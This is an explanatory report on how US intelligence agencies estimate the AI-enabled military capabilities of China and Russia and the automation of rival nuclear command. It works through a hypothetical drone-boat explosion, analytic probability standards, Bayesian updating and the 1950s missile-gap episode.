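# How the United States assesses rivals' AI-enabled military actions, and what that means in a nuclear crisis

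## What has to be assessed, and by whom

Several U.S. intelligence agencies and military commands assess what the armed forces of rival states, chiefly China and Russia, can do and what those states' leaders intend to do with them. This work now also covers AI-enabled forces, meaning military units or weapons that rely on machine learning to sense, decide, move or strike. Most of it happens in peacetime and produces written estimates. In a crisis, though, analysts must judge single events within hours or minutes, and when both sides have nuclear weapons, a misreading can escalate a conflict that neither side wanted.

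A hypothetical case shows what the United States has to find out. American and Chinese warships have faced each other for a week near a disputed reef. Before dawn, an uncrewed boat, one of a dozen in the area, runs into an American destroyer and explodes, killing several sailors. Within the hour, Beijing says the boat malfunctioned.

All of this is plausible. In July, Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, reported that US Central Command had sent three Corsair uncrewed boats against a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. Later that month Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, described an encounter between a Chinese warship and an American company's uncrewed boat. Doubt about the target has also arisen before. Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for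 at least the second time*, reported that when the destroyer USS Mason shot down an attack drone heading towards it in December 2023, officials were not sure that the drone was aimed at the ship.

After the explosion, U.S. officials would want to know what the boat could do, who or what decided to strike, what the Chinese leadership intends, and whether nuclear forces are involved.

*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, separates what a rival could check about uncrewed craft from what it could not. A rival could check position, speed, markings, broadcasts and sometimes visible weapons, but not most of what matters after an explosion: whether a person was steering, what rules the boat follows when another ship comes close, which state controls it, and whether it carries a nuclear weapon. The main reason,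 according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a grant-maker's account of a workshop at the same think tank, is that a remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one differ in software, which nobody can inspect from a distance. Many remotely piloted craft may also have autonomous functions that start when the radio link fails, so if the destroyer was jamming that night, the Americans may themselves have switched the boat from remote to autonomous control.

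That makes it hard to say who decided to attack. China's leader may have ordered it, a fleet commander may have acted on standing authority, or the software may have selected the destroyer, correctly or incorrectly under its own rules. The attack may also have resulted from an error of internal coordination. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, says in *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* that uncrewed systems make such errors more likely, and that a state's tactical actions can then drift away from its strategic intentions.

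The leadership's intent is a separate matter, since a government can exploit an accident or regret an order. CNAS distinguishes accidental escalation, in which an unplanned incident makes a conflict worse, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but fails to foresee the effect on the other. Its example of inadvertent escalation is Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which brought Britain into the war.

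An incident can involve nuclear forces even when no warhead is present. Each side also worries about threats to its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it expects to survive a first attack and use in reply. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI able to find submarines and mobile launchers reliably could erode a state's trust in that force and add to the temptation to strike first. If the boat belonged to a group that had been tracking American missile submarines, the incident would be much more serious than the damage to the destroyer.

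### From collection to the president

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the eighteen organisations of the US intelligence community. It sets their analytic rules and houses the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views into joint estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon and for commanders in the field. The military services have their own intelligence centres, which study the equipment their forces would face: the Office of Naval Intelligence covers ships and submarines, the National Air and Space Intelligence Center covers aircraft and missiles, and the National Ground Intelligence Center covers land forces.

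US Strategic Command, in Nebraska, plans nuclear operations and commands the forces that would carry them out, so it uses all these judgements. Crews at the Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, watch for launches. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, judges whether a launch threatens the continent.

In the case of the boat, the evidence would at first be scattered among the destroyer's radar recordings, intercepted radio traffic, satellite pictures and pieces of hull. Specialists at the agencies that collect signals and imagery turn such material into reports that others can use. Naval Intelligence would compare the wreckage with known Chinese boats. The Defense Intelligence Agency would look for changes in the readiness of Chinese units elsewhere, and CIA analysts would concentrate on the leadership. They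 would then exchange drafts, argue, and record any remaining disagreement. A finished judgement reaches the president in a classified summary called the President's Daily Brief or at a meeting of the National Security Council.

First reports travel faster than analysis. The regional command tells the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, whose watch officers alert senior officials, and the intelligence agencies have their own fast channel for what they call critical information. A president may therefore hear that a Chinese boat has attacked a destroyer hours before anyone has weighed the evidence that it was an attack. ODNI says that analysts are there to inform decisions, not to recommend policy. They may tell the president how likely it is that Beijing ordered the attack, but not whether to retaliate.

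At several points in this process, people use decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The hazard is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt. Shanahan worries most about officials who do not know that AI has shaped the information they see, because they have no reason to question it.

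The institutions themselves have had an unsettled year. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence on July 28, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). The office he took over had already undergone job cuts, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). In June, former CIA official O'Neill had suggested in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026) that the office might no longer be competing to advise the president. Curlee complains in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances teach analysts to keep quiet. By November, the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council, and bad relations were disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress,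 according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026).

These accounts are relevant to whether the Council would have the right China specialist on the morning of the explosion, and whether that person would volunteer an unwelcome view. None of them measures whether American estimates have become less accurate.

### Warning of intentions and warning of missiles

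"Warning" covers two different jobs. The first, strategic warning, involves judging a rival's intentions. Over weeks or months, analysts look for signs that the rival is preparing to fight, such as cancelled leave, unusual numbers of submarines putting to sea, or warheads moving out of storage. They have time to request more intelligence and to change their minds.

Early warning means detecting missile launches and judging what they mean. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines, and radars track the missiles later in flight. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear crises, but only minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario, where a state fires before the incoming warheads land.

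The two jobs affect each other. Officers who have read for a week that China may be preparing for war will interpret an odd radar track differently from officers who have had no such warning, and often they should. But if the slow judgement is wrong, the error carries into the fast one, when nobody has time to re-examine it.

### What nuclear command and control consists of

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. American doctrine uses the term more narrowly, for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. It calls the communications and other systems that carry this authority NC3.

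Shanahan sets out the five functions that doctrine assigns to the narrow sense:

- *Force management*: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- *Planning*: preparing and changing the plans for using them.
- *Situation monitoring*: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events.
- *Decision-making*: assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use nuclear weapons.
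- *Force direction*: carrying out the decision, which includes stopping an operation or disabling weapons.

The list matters because the question "has China put AI into its nuclear command?" has no single answer. A program that predicts when a missile engine needs repair belongs to force management. One that labels satellite images belongs to situation monitoring, and its mistakes could be passed on to a leader. Evidence that China uses the repair program would not show that it also has software that decides whether to launch.

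The line between nuclear and ordinary military systems is also blurred. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. The destroyer in the invented case is not a nuclear ship, but American commanders would use its radar picture to help them monitor the situation.

### Automation, machine learning and delegation

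Discussions of military AI often confuse how a machine works with what it is permitted to do. Automation means that a machine performs steps people used to perform, and it can do so by following fixed rules that engineers wrote. The US military was already using it in the late 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network began to match up radar tracks of incoming bombers and direct fighters and missiles towards them, work that had taken a great deal of rapid human labour. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* that SAGE was artificial intelligence by the standards of its day.

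In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The program may then respond unexpectedly to something unlike those examples. This makes a rival's system harder to assess, even for someone who has stolen a copy, because reading the code does not reveal what the program will do in every situation.

Delegation is authority given in advance to a machine or a junior commander to act without a fresh order. It does not require machine learning. A captain who may fire in self-defence has delegated authority, and so does the American CAPTOR mine, which lies under water until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship (Leys 2018, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*). By contrast, a learned program that picks out vehicles in photographs for an analyst has no authority to act. If American divers recovered a neural network from the wreck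 of the boat, they would have proof of machine learning but would still not know whether anyone had authorised the boat to attack.

States delegate partly because communications fail in war. Leys describes an extreme case, a swarm deliberately built so that it cannot receive orders from its commanders. Nobody could call such a swarm back, so observers could not infer, as they usually would, that continued attacks mean the state still wants to attack.

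### Likelihood and confidence

American analysts express uncertainty under Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It gives them seven steps of likelihood, with two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
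| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale is still in force. James Clapper, then the director, signed the directive on January 2, 2015. Later technical amendments concern annual training and the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints of bias or political pressure. ODNI records that the director approved the standards again in June 2023. The directive was on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026, and in July the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still listed it with its January 2015 date. Neither list shows a revision from 2025 or 2026, although an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, has called for one.

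For nuclear questions, the scale is coarse for low probabilities. A one-in-twenty chance and a one-in-a-hundred chance of nuclear attack both count as "remote", and the scale has no term for a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

Confidence is a separate measure of how well supported a judgement is, based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An estimate on the boat might read: "The Chinese leadership probably did not order the strike. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one intercepted conversation." Low confidence here means that the next piece of evidence could change the estimate a lot, in either direction. A reader who merged the two statements might wrongly take it to mean that an order was fairly probable.

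The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence Council's 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined them on an explanatory page. High confidence meant that the information was of high quality or that the question allowed a solid judgement. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence meant that the information was doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

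Analysts must also assess plausible alternative explanations, state the assumptions their argument depends on, and explain what would follow if those assumptions were wrong. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and organises itself as one's own side does, is particularly damaging in work on foreign forces. An analyst might assume, for instance, that a Chinese captain has the same freedom to act as an American one.

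### Bayes's rule

The directive tells analysts how to report a probability but gives them no formula for reaching one. The standard account of how evidence should change a probability is Bayes's rule. In words: begin with how probable the hypothesis was before the new evidence, then ask how much more, or less, to be expected that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In odds form:

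odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, that the Chinese leadership ordered the strike. Beijing then says that the boat malfunctioned. The analyst thinks Beijing would say this nine times in ten whether or not it gave the order, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3.

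Next, a satellite shows the other Chinese boats turning back to port. The analyst would expect to see this one time in ten after a deliberate attack and five times in ten otherwise, a ratio of 1 to 5. The odds of a deliberate attack fall to 1 to 15, a probability of about 6%, and the official wording changes from "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. An analyst who got "one time in ten" by imagining what the US Navy would do has assumed that the rival would behave the same way (mirror-imaging), and that mistake will carry through to the answer. If a second agency reports the same satellite pass, multiplying by one-fifth again would count one observation twice.

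A president can find a statement useful even if it is worthless as evidence. Leys imagines Russia shooting down a Turkish jet and blaming its own autonomous targeting system, a claim no outsider can check. The United States could accept the excuse anyway to avoid a war. That decision is for policymakers, and analysts who let it influence their estimate of what happened would break the directive's rule on political independence.

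### What the public can see

Outsiders can read the rules for intelligence analysis but very little of the analysis itself. ODNI publishes its directives and a yearly overview, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), whose foreword offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting". Commanders testify to Congress in general terms. The detailed estimates stay secret, as do most of the intercepts and images behind them and the war plans they inform.

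Most of the quality checks are also not public. Each year ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, and interviews hundreds of senior readers, and it must by law report the results to Congress. The product evaluations use the analytic standards as their core criteria, so they mainly test how analysts reasoned and wrote, and a well-argued judgement can still be wrong.

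Researchers outside government therefore rely on public evidence. For a study that the State Department commissioned, McDonnell and colleagues searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and built a table of the known steps each country had taken to use AI in nuclear operations. They used it to draw up a hypothetical set of AI-enabled nuclear forces for about 2035, which experts then discussed in two one-day workshops. This method can find what officials announce and what military writers debate, but it may include exaggerated claims and will miss any programme that left no public trace. It also misses more about China and Russia, since McDonnell and colleagues found the United States far more open about its military uses of AI than either country.

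## Estimating what a rival's AI-enabled forces can do

Of the things US officials would want to know after the explosion near the reef, analysts can study only the boat's capabilities years in advance. For older weapons, they start with the hardware. Satellites photograph missiles and launchers, so analysts can count them. A missile's size and fuel limit its range, and during test flights it transmits measurements that others can intercept.

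Software gives analysts far less to measure than hardware does, and an update can change a whole fleet's capabilities overnight. Performance also depends on conditions. A program that recognises 95 ships out of 100 in clear daylight pictures may recognise only 50 in fog, and fewer once the other side starts disguising its ships. Analysts therefore need to know the success rate, the conditions that produced it, and roughly how often those conditions would occur in a war.

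In its March 2026 threat assessment, ODNI projects that the number of missiles able to threaten American territory will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It gives no similar figure for AI, and it is hard to say what such a figure would count.

### What each kind of source can show

The earliest evidence usually comes from doctrine and military journals, because armed forces discuss a kind of war before they buy equipment for it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the RAND Corporation, a think tank, describes how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees integrating AI as essential to its goals. The most ambitious of these is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century. Such writing is good evidence of what a military wants and what worries it. But an officer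 who writes that AI will direct swarms of drones may be describing an experiment, arguing for a budget or repeating the party line.

Technical papers provide more evidence because they describe a method and report a test. But the researchers normally choose the test data, so a high score is little evidence that a system would work against an opponent who is hiding. News of research can also correct estimates based only on a country's own industry. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. An analyst who judged Chinese military AI only by the quality of Chinese models could therefore rate it too low.

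Procurement notices are better evidence of intent because they come with a budget and a deadline. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026).

Their collection leaves out classified requests, and they found no requests in it for a major weapons system. It is also broad, because they used keywords and a language model to pick out any request that might involve AI, including those for data collection and smart manufacturing, so 9,000 is not a count of military AI programmes. They did not count requests by task, because many covered several tasks or gave too little detail. Some wording was also ambiguous, since the Chinese term for "target" can simply mean an object to detect, and an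 "algorithm" in a space request may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretations.

A contract award is evidence one step closer to a working system. In the CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years. Established defence firms led, but newer vendors and research institutions also played a consequential part. An award shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not that the product arrived or worked. Total spending doesn't show what a military can do with AI either. In 2021 CSET researchers estimated that China was investing roughly as much in military AI as the United States, but they still could not tell how AI would alter the military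 balance.

Parades prove that a vehicle exists, at least as a shell. China's parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators could not tell how much any of these machines could do without a human operator.

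Analysts can learn more from a rival's exercises if they have recordings of the radio traffic. A remotely piloted craft needs a steady stream of commands, so analysts can look for that stream and watch what the craft does when it stops. Repeated success is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the organisers choose the weather and an unreliable system can succeed by chance. A system that fails one time in four would get through ten independent trials without a failure about 6% of the time.

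The organisers lose that control in combat, where an opponent jams, hides and shoots back, and wreckage falls where others can collect it. US Army analysts used such evidence from Ukraine in *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025). One example is a jet-powered version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, which Ukrainian teams found in June 2025 carrying an AI computing platform that could navigate despite jamming. Engineers can identify a recovered drone's processor, which limits the size of program it can run, and its cameras, which limit what it can see.

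Analysts cannot learn from one wreck how many other drones carried the same equipment or how often it worked. They can also read too much into wreckage. A caption in the Army study describes much of the destroyed Russian equipment on show in Kyiv in August 2022 as AI-enabled but gives no evidence. Even sound findings soon go out of date. ODNI notes that both sides in Ukraine devise measures and countermeasures within weeks. Analysts have almost no such evidence for China, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

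Intercepted messages and human agents are the hardest sources to obtain, but they are the only ones likely to reveal failures that a rival has kept private. A genuine test report, or a squadron's complaint that its software keeps losing targets, could be stronger evidence than many journal articles. But contractors exaggerate to generals, and generals to ministers, so even an accurate intercept can contain exaggerated claims. Some informants also have a stake in what analysts conclude. Part of the Army analysts' evidence on Chinese technology in Russian drones comes from Ukrainian intelligence services, which have excellent access to the wreckage but also good reason to want more pressure on Beijing.

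### What the public assessments conclude

ODNI's section on AI is short and deals more with national strength than with weapons. ODNI calls China "the most capable competitor" and says China aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. It credits China with a sizeable pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing partnerships abroad. It also says that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, and that it could help design weapons, support cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

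The section does not link these uses to any Chinese unit or weapon, and ODNI gives no likelihood or confidence level for the ranking. A country can rank second in the world in AI and still have a navy that uses it badly, so a commander can learn little from the ranking about the boats near the reef.

ODNI does discuss the difficulty of detection, but in its section on weapons of mass destruction, where it says that dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, make new capabilities harder to detect and track. The problem is probably at least as bad for AI. A company can train a program to recognise ships for a port authority, and a navy can then adapt it to find warships without building anything visible to satellites.

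The Department of War (the Pentagon) is more specific in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), one of the reports on China that it sends lawmakers every year. This edition mostly describes 2024. Chinese industry was by then delivering AI to the PLA, but the uncrewed systems it advertised as intelligent were less independent than it claimed. They generally still needed people to program fixed targets beforehand, steer them remotely or supply a great deal of other input.

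The Pentagon also treats computer chips as a limit. In 2024 China's AI sector still lacked enough high-performance chips, although companies were working around American export controls. According to the Pentagon, the AI company DeepSeek and its parent had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series chips, and the electronics company Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip dies from Taiwan. Chips are the closest thing in this field to something analysts can count. But the count measures how much computing China can devote to building and running large models, and the program inside a drone may need very little. This information is also about two years old, and the Pentagon observed that Chinese language models had been closing the gap with American ones.

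The Army analysts describe Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons as "varied, but insufficient". In Ukraine, Russia has used AI mainly to process data. It has also adapted drones to recognise targets and fly in swarms, and it is testing ground robots. The analysts blame the shortfall on sanctions, the flight of capital and IT specialists, and a military culture that resists ideas from below. To compensate, Russia has relied on China for parts and software.

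They also describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "emerging alliance". Three months later, ODNI judged that relations among the four were limited and mostly bilateral, and that even the phrase "adversary alignment" overstated their cooperation. The disagreement affects estimates of Chinese forces because, if Russia shares its combat data and software with China, the war in Ukraine is improving Chinese weapons as well as Russian ones.

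*Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* gives much stronger evidence of trade than of joint development. It cites Chinese components in Russian drones, but its main evidence of shared research is a plan by the Russian bank Sberbank to work with Chinese scientists, which has no specific link to the battlefield. The Department of War says mutual distrust probably keeps China and Russia from cooperating on matters that either considers sensitive. ODNI's more cautious wording therefore seems right, although China can learn a good deal from the war just by watching it.

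### From "intelligentized" warfare to a fielded system

"Intelligentized" warfare is the PLA's name for the war it expects to fight once AI, large-scale data analysis and advanced computing are used throughout its forces. Chinese leaders present it as the third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation and the building of information networks. Probasco and colleagues explain that it serves two ideas in Chinese doctrine. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help to find the weak points to strike. The ambition is well documented, but the PLA was still working out the theory, doctrine and operational concepts in 2024, according to the Department of War.

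The tenders are more concrete. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to pick out submarines from sonar data. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. They take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, and expects little from each one. They also suggest that the PLA wants decision-support systems because it does not trust its officers' judgement and hopes the systems will make up for it.

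The contract awards that McFaul and colleagues collected show that some of this money reached suppliers, but it is unclear how much of it bought working software. In July 2024, as part of a set of military reforms, the Communist Party resolved to step up investigations of collusion between the public and private sectors.

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, China displayed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter designed to control accompanying drones. It also displayed truck-mounted launch pods and aircraft fitted to release drone swarms. The Department of War judged that the advertised AI features were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. China showed more vehicles at its September 2025 parade.

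The public evidence ends with the Department of War's remark that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training. These sources do not show whether the request for control of 80 aircraft led to a finished product, which unit, if any, received it, or how often that unit succeeds with it under jamming. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know whether the requests led to workable systems that the PLA adopted, or how well any of them performed.

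After a prototype appears, a project may drop out of the public record because it failed or because it succeeded and became secret. If silence is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the silence should not change an analyst's estimate of whether the project worked. The analyst could still write that the PLA is almost certainly experimenting with software to control groups of drones, and state high confidence in a separate sentence, because the requests for it come from the PLA itself. Judging whether the software would work in a war over Taiwan would require a different kind of evidence.

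Physical limits sometimes help analysts estimate what a rival's software can do. Software that tracks missile submarines would threaten a second-strike force, but it can only work with what the sensors collect. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that underwater drones would have to be quiet and operate for long periods, with little room for batteries and equipment, and that radio and sound carry information poorly under water. Covering even the known chokepoints would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. So analysts who cannot see the software can still look for the sensors, the ships that would lay them, and the batteries.

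### Overrating and underrating

Horowitz, a political scientist, also argues that people tend to overestimate a new military technology at some points in its life and underestimate it at others. In the first of three stages, users are enthusiastic and trust the technology more than its performance justifies. He cites the American Patriot air-defence batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, when their crews had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

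After some disappointments, users trust the technology too little, even as it keeps improving. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. With more experience, users' expectations become roughly accurate. Horowitz calls his curve notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through the cycle. He also finds too little evidence so far to test how AI will affect nuclear stability.

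Horowitz is writing about people's trust in their own systems. But analysts who study a rival depend heavily on what that rival's officers write, say and buy, so they can inherit the officers' mistakes. The error in an American estimate then has two parts:

estimate − actual performance = (estimate − rival's own belief) + (rival's own belief − actual performance)

An American estimate of a rival's weapon can be wrong because analysts misjudge what the rival's commanders believe, or because the commanders are themselves mistaken. Suppose Chinese commanders believe that a new drone finds its target 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If an American spy accurately reports their belief and Washington relies on it, the estimate will be 40 points too high. A few years later, after some accidents, the commanders expect 40%, but improved software achieves 60%. An equally accurate report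 would now lead Washington to underrate the drone by 20 points. Better spying on the commanders' opinions can reduce only the first kind of error. To reduce the second, analysts need test records, captured equipment or observations of the system at work.

Analysts' own experience can also distort the estimate. Americans whose drone software keeps failing may assume that China's fails too (mirror-imaging), and those who have just seen an impressive American demonstration may assume that China's works well.

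A rival's belief about how well its AI works helps to predict what it will try, even when the belief is wrong. Horowitz warns that a military with too much faith in its AI surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. A Chinese commander who wrongly thinks that his boats can tell a destroyer from a freighter might send them closer to the American fleet than he otherwise would. Estimating how well the boats actually perform helps to predict what would happen then.

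### The missile gap

The best-known case of the United States overrating a rival's forces involved weapons that were, in principle, easy to count. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7, and in October the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest in 1962. The United States expected to have far fewer in those years, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap". In the autumn of 1961, the Soviet Union had about four R-7s ready for use, while the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles.

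The forecast described what Soviet industry could build if the country's leaders gave missiles priority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that they had by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the R-7 missile was a poor weapon that needed an enormous fixed launch site and hours of preparation, and Soviet leaders chose to build only a few while they waited for a better design. The interests of the American armed services also played a part in the estimates. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

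For several years analysts could not settle the argument over the missile gap. U-2 spy planes photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, so when the pictures showed no missile bases, believers in the gap could reply that the bases were somewhere else. The flights over the country ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

Satellites made that reply much harder to defend. The United States recovered the first film from its Corona satellites in August 1960, and over the following year the satellites photographed most of the areas where analysts expected missiles. From April 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his American and British handlers that the programme was far behind Khrushchev's claims. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. In September it fell to 10 to 25, which was still too high but no longer suggested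 that the Soviet Union was ahead.

A simple calculation shows why wider coverage mattered so much. Suppose 100 missiles are spread across 25 randomly located sites, and cameras have covered half of the possible territory. The chance that all 25 sites lie in the other half is about one in 33 million. If there is only one site, the chance of missing it is one in two. Photographs that show no missiles are therefore much more likely if the force is tiny. Real bases tend to follow railways, so the true odds were less extreme, but finding no missiles still suggested a small force.

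Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI. China's companies, engineers and chips show what the PLA could build, much as Soviet factories showed what the Soviet military could build, but analysts need other evidence to know what the PLA has built. The mistake would be harder to correct with AI because satellite photographs would not reveal that most of a drone fleet still relied on remote pilots. Analysts might have to wait for an agent like Penkovsky, a captured drone or a war to find that out.

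### Whether to assume the worst

Some officials would rather overestimate a rival's AI-enabled forces than underestimate them, because preparing for a threat that turns out to be small wastes money, while ignoring a real one may lose the United States a fleet or, in the nuclear case, its ability to retaliate. The argument is stronger for software, because a rival could improve its systems faster than the United States could build a defence. The United States has also underestimated a rival before. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that official American forecasts during the 1960s had mostly been too low about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have.

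A large potential loss can justify preparing for an unlikely threat, so analysts do not need to inflate the threat's probability. Preparing makes sense when the probability of the threat, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of preparing. If the probability is 5% and the loss would be a hundred times the cost of preparing, preparation is worth five times what it costs. An analyst who reports 50% to be safe counts the danger twice, in the probability and again in the size of the loss. If analysts do this for every threat, officials cannot tell which ones justify the spending.

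Critics of worst-case estimates add that rivals react to the preparations these estimates prompt. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he expanded American missile programmes even as the gap vanished. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to offset the American lead, and then built a very large force at home. How far the American build-up caused the Soviet one is disputed. Wohlstetter used the low forecasts of the 1960s to argue that overestimates had not been driving an arms race.

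An AI race may also lead states to field systems that do not work properly. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when states are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious safety and reliability problems. Washington and Beijing could each become that enthusiastic after an alarming estimate of the other's progress.

Some precautions carry less of this risk than others. Probasco and colleagues, whose evidence mostly concerns experiments, recommend that the Pentagon buy new technology faster and that it invest in deception and in protection against Chinese sensors. The second recommendation depends less on how good the Chinese software is, because decoys and quieter submarines would be useful against both mediocre and excellent tracking software. They would also give Beijing less cause for alarm than a hurried American programme to hunt Chinese submarines.

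## Estimating how much of its nuclear command a rival has automated

If the crisis near the reef worsened, an American president would want to know whether China could launch a nuclear missile without a new order from Xi Jinping. Analysts have less evidence about nuclear command software than about drones, because states don't display it at air shows or lose it on battlefields. Either kind of error is dangerous. An American commander who wrongly assumes that only Xi can order a launch may bomb a communications link whose failure would pass the decision to someone else, while one who wrongly assumes that a machine decides may see no point in reassuring Xi.

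The estimate is easier to make if analysts divide the steps leading to a rival's possible launch into five stages. In detection, sensors register a missile launch or an explosion. In assessment, people or software judge whether it is an attack, who is responsible and what it threatens. Planning produces the options for a reply, mostly in advance. Someone then makes the decision, and transmission carries it to the crews and missiles. According to CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the risk from AI depends on the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how AI affects the balance between attack and defence.

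### The public evidence, stage by stage

The strength of the evidence is in brackets.

| Stage | Russia | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars raise alarms automatically (strong) | Satellites and radars send alerts within minutes (fairly strong) | No known warning satellites (fairly strong) |
| Assessment | Officers judged the alarms in 1983; current software unknown (weak) | Reports of AI in radars and early-warning platforms (weak to moderate) | Almost nothing public |
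| Planning | Almost nothing public on AI | Reports of AI for simulation and modelling (weak) | Almost nothing public |
| Decision | The president, but Perimeter can pass authority to a bunker crew (moderate) | The Central Military Commission; no public sign of a machine deciding (moderate) | Kim Jong Un, but a law promises an "automatic" strike if his command comes under attack (strong on the text, weak on the mechanism) |
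| Transmission | Highly automated since the Soviet period (fairly strong) | Orders probably go straight to launch units; degree of automation unknown (weak) | State media describe a nuclear "trigger" system (weak) |

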